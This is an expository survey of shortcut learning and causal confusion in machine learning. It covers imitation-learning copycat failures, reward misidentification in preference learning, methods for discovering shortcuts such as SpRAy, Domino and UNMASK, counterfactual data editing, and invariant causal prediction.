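| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
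| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures have wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), but all three driving measures got worse as prediction improved. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't proof of it, because the figures don't measure how the policy used the history.

### The copycat problem

Past frames are useful because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. But two frames also show what the driver has just done. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting shortcut the copycat problem.

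Suppose the expert's action changes in 2 of 100 frames, once to drive off at a green light and once to brake again. A copycat policy, which always repeats the expert's last action, scores 98% on held-out data because it fails only on this minority group of two frames. A policy that relies on the traffic light but misreads it in 3% of frames scores 97%, so the copycat ranks higher. On the road, the copycat repeats its own last action, so a stopped car never starts. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described this failure, also known as the inertia problem, in 2019 in policies that received the car's speed as input.

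Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover them from its observations. They cloned experts in six simulated robot tasks, using two frames of history, and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The clones were more predictable than the experts in every task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction's squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Clones can also be more predictable because training averages out any randomness in the expert's actions, but it is harder to explain that way why some clones for Half-Cheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

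### Finding out which inputs matter

Analysing the recordings can fail to reveal the true causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, using two real causes and the previous action as a nuisance input. Each of the three inputs carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action. Once the researchers took the previous state and action into account, no input carried more than 0.03 bits, and the nuisance carried the most. The past almost determines the present state, so even a real cause adds hardly any new information.

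They therefore used experiments:

1. Give each of the $n$ inputs a switch, so that each of the $2^n$ settings is a hypothesis about which inputs are causes.
2. Train one network to imitate the expert under random settings. It receives the settings and only those inputs that are switched on.
3. Run the network in the environment under one setting and record the total reward.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts reward from the switches, use it to choose more promising settings, and repeat.

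On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the correct causes within tens of runs. The 30 inputs used for Pong allow about a billion combinations, but the linear model keeps the search manageable. The method needs a reward signal, which ordinary cloning does not. It also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

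If an expert is available, the developers can instead collect states where the settings lead to different actions, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the setting that best agrees with the expert. This worked on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games.

Ross and colleagues had already proposed a more general way to use the expert, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
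2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

With DAgger, if a copycat car sits at a green light, the expert labels every one of those frames "drive", so exceptions to the shortcut are no longer rare in the training data. Under suitable conditions, total error then grows in proportion to the episode length $T$ instead of $T^2$. The labeling takes expert time, and in de Haan and colleagues' tests DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

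### Removing the previous action

Two other methods work from recordings alone, but the developers have to know that the previous action is the problem. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which summarizes the observations, and a decoder, which chooses the action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the summary, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove useful information about the correct next action, because the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the encoder only has to hide information about the previous action that the next one doesn't provide.

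*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) works without the adversary. It trains one network on the history to predict the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, and passes that network's internal features to a second network, which also sees the current frame and chooses the action. In the 100-frame example, the first network would still be right 98 times if it always predicted "no change", but that prediction contains no previous action to copy. It can improve only by learning what happens in the other two frames.

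Some information about the previous action can still remain, since a car that is already braking can only change towards driving. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't remove all of it, but report better results than earlier methods in a driving simulator. They also assume that the current frame doesn't reveal the previous action. A visible brake light would violate that assumption, so their method would not reliably solve the problem that started this line of research.

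### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem comes from limited data or an inadequate model, rather than from causal confusion, and that feedback from the policy's own actions magnifies the errors. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy could see everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every state, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, cloning would recover that rule.

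The appropriate remedy then depends on the task. If the network can represent the expert's rule, more demonstrations should suffice. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the states that the policy reaches, the developers need to go back to the expert. Between these lies a case that Spencer and colleagues think is common, in which the network is imperfect but the expert occasionally visits every relevant state. Developers can then run the policy in a simulator and weight each recorded state by

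$$\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often the learner or the expert visits state $s$. If waiting at a green light takes up 20% of the learner's time and 1% of the expert's, those recordings count 20 times as much.

Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning came close to the expert on most standard benchmarks, scoring 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. This is weak evidence against de Haan and colleagues, whose policies also did well until they could see the previous action. A more relevant finding is that Spencer and colleagues report reasonable results from repeating experiments in papers that had reported weak cloning, including de Haan's, with better optimization and different models.

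Collecting more demonstrations would help tell the accounts apart. If the policy sees everything the expert used, enough varied demonstrations should fix the failure, and they did on some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks. Both sides agree that if the expert acted on something hidden from the policy, the failure should persist with any number of demonstrations. A second test is to change only the suspected nuisance, for example by editing the brake light in an image, and see whether the policy's action changes. This would help distinguish a policy that relies on the nuisance from one that drifts off course for other reasons.

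When there are no hidden variables, the two accounts are largely compatible. "Causal confusion" describes the rule the policy has learned, and "covariate shift" explains why that rule fails when the policy is used.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, study the case in which the expert has information that is hidden from the model. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

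The error is in how the model updates its beliefs. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The first formula is right for an action by the expert, and the second for an action by the model:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ measures how much evidence an action gives about the hidden fact $\theta$. The expert's action gives strong evidence about $\theta$, but the model's own action gives none, and "do" marks that action as an intervention by the model.

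A model that uses the wrong formula can take a failure as evidence that its action was right. In another example, a slot machine has five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The correct probability that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to 8%. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's raises the probability to 33%, and every further failure on arm 3 doubles that arm's odds against each of the others. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, such a model settled on the wrong arm. With the correct formula, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

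A similar problem arises when a language model continues its own text. If the model has written a wrong date and then treats it as a knowledgeable person's statement, it will build on the mistake. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined dialogue, not with tests on real models, and expect little harm when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

In the proposed remedy, which resembles DAgger, the model acts during training and an expert who knows the hidden fact says what the right action would have been. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from the hidden fact remains however much data the model has. Recordings alone generally cannot remove it without assumptions about what is hidden.

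### Rewards learned from preferences

Developers who can't write down a reward often learn one from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, as with the reward models for language models described earlier. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this method on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a program with access to the true reward to supply 52,326 preferences per task, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

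| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failed policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not in policy training. In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon further in that direction rather than closer to the mouth, and the robot moved it towards the back of the patient's head. The spoon's position was relevant to the task, so deleting irrelevant inputs could not have fixed this.

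Irrelevant inputs caused the failure in the reaching task, where the arm learned to spin because speed had been slightly correlated with reward. Removing such inputs greatly improved performance. Hidden causes were also harmful. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success in feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited view.

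Random errors in the preferences made the policies worse while test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing policies for leaving the states covered by the preference data, but this made performance even worse. They see more promise in asking for new preferences as the policy changes, which applies DAgger's idea to rewards.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) points out that causal confusion can make an agent pursue the wrong goal or no goal at all. In goal misgeneralization, however, an agent can pursue the wrong goal even if the training reward is correct.

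### Driving planners and robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Planners that copy the car's past motion can still score well in tests on recorded drives. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite a 2024 finding that a simple network using the car's own motion could beat far more elaborate driving systems. They built a harder test of about 9,100 cases by taking 3,888 recorded scenes and adding destinations that required a different turn or lane.

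A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51.0% of the original scenes and 20.6% of the new cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the planner followed its most probable path without regard to the destination. When they had it follow whichever of its six candidate paths ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 30.8% of the new cases. They don't report that version's score on the original scenes, so the effect of the new destinations remains unclear. A low score also doesn't prove that the planner copies the car's past motion, since unusual turns may be harder. Testing for copying would require changing the past motion while keeping the scene and destination fixed.

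Adding reinforcement learning, which trains the planner on rewards from its own simulated driving, raised success on the new cases to 49.6% and made the planner less likely to get stuck. But collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the car left the road in 26.8% of cases, up from 8.9%.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, cite research in which general robot policies also took shortcuts, tying their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignoring the instruction. Their own method uses a small module to correct a large, fixed robot policy. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the policy had proposed.

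Giving the module the proposed action as input made the robot worse. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the policy succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself, 40.0% with a module that received the proposed action, and 95.0% with one that received only the action's size. These are averages over just 10 trials. On a real robot that had to plug in three kinds of connector, two hours of human corrections raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%, while retraining the whole policy on the same amount of human work gave 20.0%.

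Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to causal confusion and prove that it is inevitable in the sense that a module that sees the proposed action can cancel it exactly, so learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. They add that no amount of data would remove this shortcut. But with enough data, a clone of the operator would perform well. The theorem therefore explains why a small module fails after only a few corrections, and this explanation is closer to Spencer and colleagues' account of limited data than to one based on a hidden cause.

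## How can an unknown shortcut be found, and can edited data remove it?

Most of the tests described so far began when someone suspected a particular shortcut, such as the background, the hospital or the word "not", and compared examples with and without it. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires suspecting the shortcut in advance, because someone has to record the spurious feature for every test example before sorting the examples into groups.

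A shortcut is easy to miss when no one knows which feature to check. Suppose a model's only errors are on the 1% of test images where an unrecorded feature is misleading. Sorting the images by an unrelated feature won't reveal the problem, because the model will score about 99% on each group, the same as its overall average.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a classifier to recognize the sound of liquid from clips that also contained women's speech. Its recall, averaged over liquid and other clips, was 0.85 when the liquid test clips contained speech and 0.58 when they didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. They knew to test liquid clips without speech because they had chosen the speech themselves.

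Knowing the groups may not be enough either. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built datasets of 1,000 images. The validation set had only two images from the smallest group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models.

### Clustering explanations

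One way to search is to look at what the model responds to in each image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated part of this work with a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Make a heatmap for each image by dividing the model's score $f(x)$ among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares $R_p$ add up to it: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.
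2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Have a person inspect the clusters that stand clearly apart from the rest.

For a classifier that relied on the copyright tag in horse pictures, SpRAy produced four clusters. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. A neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognize aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed this.

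These individual successes don't show how often SpRAy works. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended it to larger datasets by ranking classes according to how well their clusters separate, so a person can check the most suspicious classes first. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or the minority groups were very small. Gender in portraits, for example, involves hair, makeup and the shape of the face, so the heatmaps don't form clear clusters.

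Bolaños and colleagues measured how often a related method finds shortcuts. They kept the parts of each sound clip that most affected the classifier, had six audio-language models describe them, and used another language model to find recurring descriptions. The method exposed three of the four shortcuts their classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, the method produced only the description "continuous sound".

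### Do people notice a shortcut in an explanation?

A heatmap is useful only if someone recognizes what is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts, including a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the feature to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

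Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the researchers knew to look for it. On images without the tag, they gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong with the model. Blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. The heatmaps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag for normal models that didn't rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When participants had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for models that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. So explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with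 only one explanation method, which measures the model's sensitivity to concepts that the user specifies.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. But even if the explanations of two models differ measurably, a person who has only one of the models may not notice anything wrong.

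A 2026 test asked whether heatmaps can at least warn of individual errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. They scored each heatmap by its concentration on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

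Adding this score to the network's confidence hardly helped to detect errors. The results ruled out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 at any site for either network. For one network, heatmaps more focused on the chest went with slightly more errors at the NIH, after adjustment for confidence, but with fewer in Hanoi. A warning system tuned at the NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi with the heatmap score than without it.

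This is strong evidence against using that score as an alarm, but it doesn't rule out finding shortcuts by comparing many heatmaps. The score also can't distinguish a diseased lung from a chest drain, since both are in the chest.

Combining detection methods can reduce false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on artificial data with no shortcut, and three of them reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms. But the user has to name the attribute to test, such as sex or age, so the toolkit can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

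### Grouping the model's errors

Another approach starts from the mistakes. If a bird detector has learned to respond to sky, many of its false alarms will be pictures of empty sky. Finding such groups is called slice discovery. The method of Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, has three steps:

1. *Embed:* turn each image into a list of numbers $z$ with CLIP or a similar model that can also embed text.
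2. *Slice:* find groups $S$ whose members have similar images, true labels $y$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}$.
3. *Describe:* choose the phrase whose embedding best matches what distinguishes the group from its class.

The second step fits a model in which each group contributes

$$P(S)\,P(z \mid S)\,\big[P(y \mid S)\,P(\hat{y} \mid S)\big]^{\gamma}$$

to the probability of an example. A larger $\gamma$ gives groups with more uniform errors, while a smaller one gives groups that look more alike.

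Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, where they knew which groups the model handled badly. It found the right group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the natural-image settings based on a correlation, which are closest to shortcut learning, its first description of a group was right 41% of the time.

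In those correlation settings, though, a much simpler method, sorting examples only by their true and predicted labels, found the groups better than Domino's second step did. This makes sense for a strong shortcut, because the false positives then mostly have the spurious feature and the false negatives mostly lack it. A developer can therefore start by looking through these two sets of errors.

Slice discovery needs labelled examples on which the shortcut fails. If every bird in the test set is in the sky and every picture of the sky has a bird in it, the detector's reliance on the sky causes no errors for slice discovery to group.

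### Proposing patterns and testing them

With text, a language model can propose shortcuts and help test them. *UNMASK* does this in four steps:

1. Show a language model training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns. For each pattern, it also writes a short program that checks whether a text contains it.
2. Run the programs on the training data. Keep patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
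3. Check whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and measure the effect on the classifier.

The effect is the change in the probability of the associated label $y_k$ when the original text $x$ becomes the edited text $x'$:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x)$$

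A clearly negative average means that the classifier had been using the pattern, or something else that the edit changed.

On MultiNLI, the second step left ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised the odds of contradiction about tenfold. Neither model relied on it, though a search for correlations alone would have ranked it as a serious problem.

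The patterns also helped repair a model. On CivilComments, where models have to recognize toxic comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for groups of people, and together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled. Refitting BERT's last layer on data balanced by nine of the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about what Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human labels. The same repair didn't help on MultiNLI. The best method there was to retrain the whole model, which raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, still not far above chance.

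These were well-known shortcuts in public datasets, so the language model may have read about them. That makes the result weaker evidence that *UNMASK* can find new ones. *UNMASK* also can't find a shortcut that no short program can detect, such as a writing style. An edit may change more than the intended pattern, although in a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their original label.

The first two steps also work on the preference data used to train reward models, where they revealed correlations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. This experiment did not test a reward model, and some of the correlations may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request.

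### Removing features inside the model

A developer can also search for unwanted features inside the network. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They estimated which features most affected a classifier's answers, judged from examples what each one represented, and switched off those irrelevant to the task.

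In one test, researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy was about 62%. After they removed features related to gender and retrained it on the same biased data, its accuracy rose to about 93%, as good as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. They needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses to make this correction. But gender is easy to recognize in a feature's examples, and a subtler shortcut might be harder to spot.

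Later results for a simpler approach, which removes a single direction from the activity, are mixed. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the spurious feature, $h$ the network's activity and $z$ its average on examples without the feature, the corrected activity is

$$h' = (I - vv^{\top})h + vv^{\top}z$$

Every example then has the same value along $v$. Delzer and Bender explain that this is safe only if the core feature's direction is roughly perpendicular to $v$. The correction leaves 80% of the core signal if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, but only 44% if it is 0.9.

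The experiments with *UNMASK* included a related method, LEACE, which removes everything that a linear classifier could use to recover a feature. LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. On CivilComments it raised worst-group accuracy to 65.4%, but refitting the last layer raised it more. These experiments erased the directions of known patterns and didn't use sparse autoencoders, so they don't directly test the method of Marks and colleagues.

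### Rewriting examples

Shortcuts can also be countered by editing the training data instead of the model. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews while changing as little text as possible. When the original and rewritten reviews are combined, a word like "horror" appears equally often with both labels unless the workers changed it.

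A recurrent network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79% of original test reviews but only 56% of rewritten ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to about 82% and 92%. The second gain is partly due to familiarity, because the same workers produced the rewritten training and test reviews under the same instructions.

Edited data can also be used just for testing. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. Each example and its variants form a contrast set. Models scored up to 25 points lower on the variants than on the original tests. A stricter score counts a set only if the model gets every example in it right, so a model that ignores the edited words fails any set in which the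 edit changed the answer. Low scores show that a model hasn't learned the distinction, but not which feature it used instead.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation also edits images, using an image generator to change each training image just enough to reverse the classifier's prediction. A teacher then decides whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier was responding to something irrelevant, and the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, and the method can work even if the shortcut has no exceptions in the data. Delzer and Bender found it the most consistently effective of the five methods they compared, but their teacher could be an unbiased model standing in for a human expert. A human expert would need time to judge the images and might make mistakes.

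### Edited X-rays

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy similar. Two radiology readers assessed 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. For six of eight conditions, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of images.

The researchers used it to test four existing models on X-rays that originally had no disease. Adding one disease generally raised the models' predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised even the least affected model's predictions for every other tested disease. But edits meant to add fluid in the lungs (edema) also produced an enlarged heart in 92% of images, and edits for the other conditions did so in 35% to 50%, so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart was often correct.

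Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on NIH X-rays and edited versions of them. The table gives the AUCs of this model and two published ones on PadChest, the Spanish collection.

| Finding | NIH only | NIH plus edited images | Several collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Edema | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.882 |
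| Pneumonia | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| Hernia | 0.784 | 0.898 | 0.958 |
| Lung mass | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

The edited images seem to have helped with hernia in particular, but most of the other gains are small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the edited images, because the published NIH model used a different data split. The new model relied much less on other diseases, but it learned a slight shortcut in the opposite direction. Every edit had added exactly one disease, so the model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

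Some edits don't target any particular shortcut. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched and warped chest X-rays during training. This takes little compute, but it reduced the gaps in error rates by only about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes.

### What edits leave unprotected

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), Nitish Joshi and He He studied two crowdsourced collections of rewritten texts. They found that the features people edit are reliable, but that training on the edits can keep a model from learning other reliable features. For example, if a worker changes only "brilliant" to "dull" in a film review, the model may learn to rely on those two words and ignore others that also express the reviewer's opinion.

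| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Label | positive | negative |
| Edited word | "brilliant" | "dull" |
| Unedited evidence | "my friends loved it" | "my friends loved it" |
| Spurious feature | comedy | comedy |

The genre no longer predicts the label within this pair, which is the purpose of the edit. But the phrase "my friends loved it" no longer predicts the label either, although it is real evidence about the film. Nothing in the pair distinguishes unedited evidence from a spurious feature, so training on many such pairs weakens a model's reliance on both. The model may then do worse on reviews that express an opinion in ways the workers rarely edited.

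Joshi and He also found that edits can strengthen an existing shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 100 contradictions, 10 of them with "not", and 100 other examples, 5 of them with "not". Of the 15 examples with "not", 67% are contradictions. If workers add 100 contradictions, 40 of them with "not", and 100 other examples, 5 of them with "not", the share rises to 83% of 60. More varied edits would help, as would running a search such as *UNMASK* on the edited data before training.

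### When to collect new examples instead

If developers can find real examples that break the shortcut, collecting them is usually safer than editing data. For instance, a hospital can look for X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before doctors inserted a drain. These images capture the real differences between untreated and treated patients, whereas an editing tool that erases the drain may leave traces of its own. Collecting data is also better when the shortcut is unknown, because data from a new hospital can break correlations that nobody thought to edit.

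The results on PadChest support the same conclusion. On five of six findings, the model trained on several collections beat the one trained with edited images. But it had far more training data, which may have included X-rays from PadChest itself, so this doesn't show that real images are better than the same number of edited ones.

Editing data makes more sense when exceptions are too rare or dangerous to collect, or when the aim is to test whether a model uses a particular feature. Even then, some real exceptions help check that the repair works outside the edited data.

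New data can also introduce a new shortcut, as happened with the early COVID-19 detectors, whose positive and negative images came from different sources. Each new source should therefore supply examples of every class, in similar proportions where possible.

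## Which correlations survive a change of environment, and can training select them?

Developers who have data from several hospitals or cameras usually pool it. If they keep the sources separate, they can compare them to find which correlations are the same in every source and which vary. Researchers have tried to build training methods on this comparison, drawing on the theory of causation, which helps explain why some correlations are more stable than others.

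### Cause, effect and common cause

Suppose a model estimates people's blood pressure from their salt intake, the reading on a cheap home monitor, and how grey their hair is. All three are correlated with blood pressure, but for different reasons:

- Salt intake is a *cause* of blood pressure.
- The monitor reading is an *effect* of it.
- Grey hair has a *common cause* with it, namely age.

A causal graph records this with arrows from causes to effects:

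$$\text{salt} \to \text{pressure} \to \text{reading}, \qquad \text{hair} \leftarrow \text{age} \to \text{pressure}$$

An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Cutting salt lowers blood pressure, but recalibrating the monitor or dyeing someone's hair doesn't.

Each correlation fails under different changes. A new brand of monitor alters the relation between the reading and blood pressure, and in a town where most people dye their hair, hair colour is a poor predictor of age. Neither change alters how salt and age affect blood pressure. In general, the relation between an outcome and its direct causes survives any intervention on the other variables, as long as the model includes all the direct causes and nothing changes the mechanism that produces the outcome.

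### Predicting an effect or predicting a cause

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish causal prediction, where the input $X$ causes the output $Y$, from anticausal prediction, where $Y$ causes $X$. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so either can change without the other.

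In causal prediction, then, $P(Y \mid X)$ should stay the same when the inputs change. A model may still need retraining, because a simple function that fits the old inputs may fit the new ones badly. In anticausal prediction, the stable quantity is $P(X \mid Y)$, and the one the model needs depends on how common each label is:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

Diagnosing a disease from an X-ray is anticausal, since the disease causes the shadow on the image. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. At the pneumonia rate of 34.2% in Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai data, a patient with the shadow has an 81% probability of pneumonia. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the probability is 9%. Developers who know the new rate can correct for it with the formula above. If a new scanner also changes how pneumonia looks, $P(X \mid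 Y)$ has changed too, and the correction is not enough.

The causal direction between image and label depends on where the label comes from. Schölkopf and colleagues treat reading handwritten digits as anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) includes a dialogue in which one speaker argues that most image classification is causal, because annotators look at the picture and then choose the label. Predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray would still be anticausal. The speakers suggest that ordinary training works so well on annotated data because the image causes the label.

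But a network may not learn a relation between image and label even when that relation is stable. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every environment, yet networks still use the background to predict it.

### Invariant causal prediction

Stability can also be used in reverse, to find causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, do this by checking which sets of inputs have the same relation to the outcome in every environment:

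1. For every subset of the inputs, fit a regression that predicts the outcome.
2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the size of the errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

An example with two towns shows why the third step is necessary. In both towns, blood pressure is salt intake plus random noise, and the monitor reading is blood pressure plus more noise. Both noises have a variance of 1. The towns differ only in the variance of salt intake, which is 1 in town A and 4 in town B.

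| Inputs | Coefficients, A and B | Error variance, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2 and 5 | rejected |
| Salt | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | passes |
| Reading | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | rejected |
| Salt and reading | 0.5 each in both towns | 0.5 and 0.5 | passes |

The last subset includes the reading, which is an effect, but it still passes because these two towns use the same monitor. Salt is the only input in both subsets that passed, so the method returns only salt.

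If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a subset, then with at least 95% probability every reported input is a true cause. The method can still miss causes. If the towns had differed only in their monitors, blood pressure would have had the same distribution in both, the empty subset would have passed, and the method would have reported nothing. It also reports nothing when there is only one environment.

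Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in ordinary observations. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

The guarantee assumes that no intervention acts on the outcome itself, and Peters and colleagues mostly consider cases where no hidden variable influences the outcome. Testing every subset is slow, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets. The method also suits images poorly, because individual pixels don't cause the outcomes developers want to predict.

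### Counterfactual invariance

For text and images, it is easier to name something that should not matter than to list the causes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this variable $Z$ and write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

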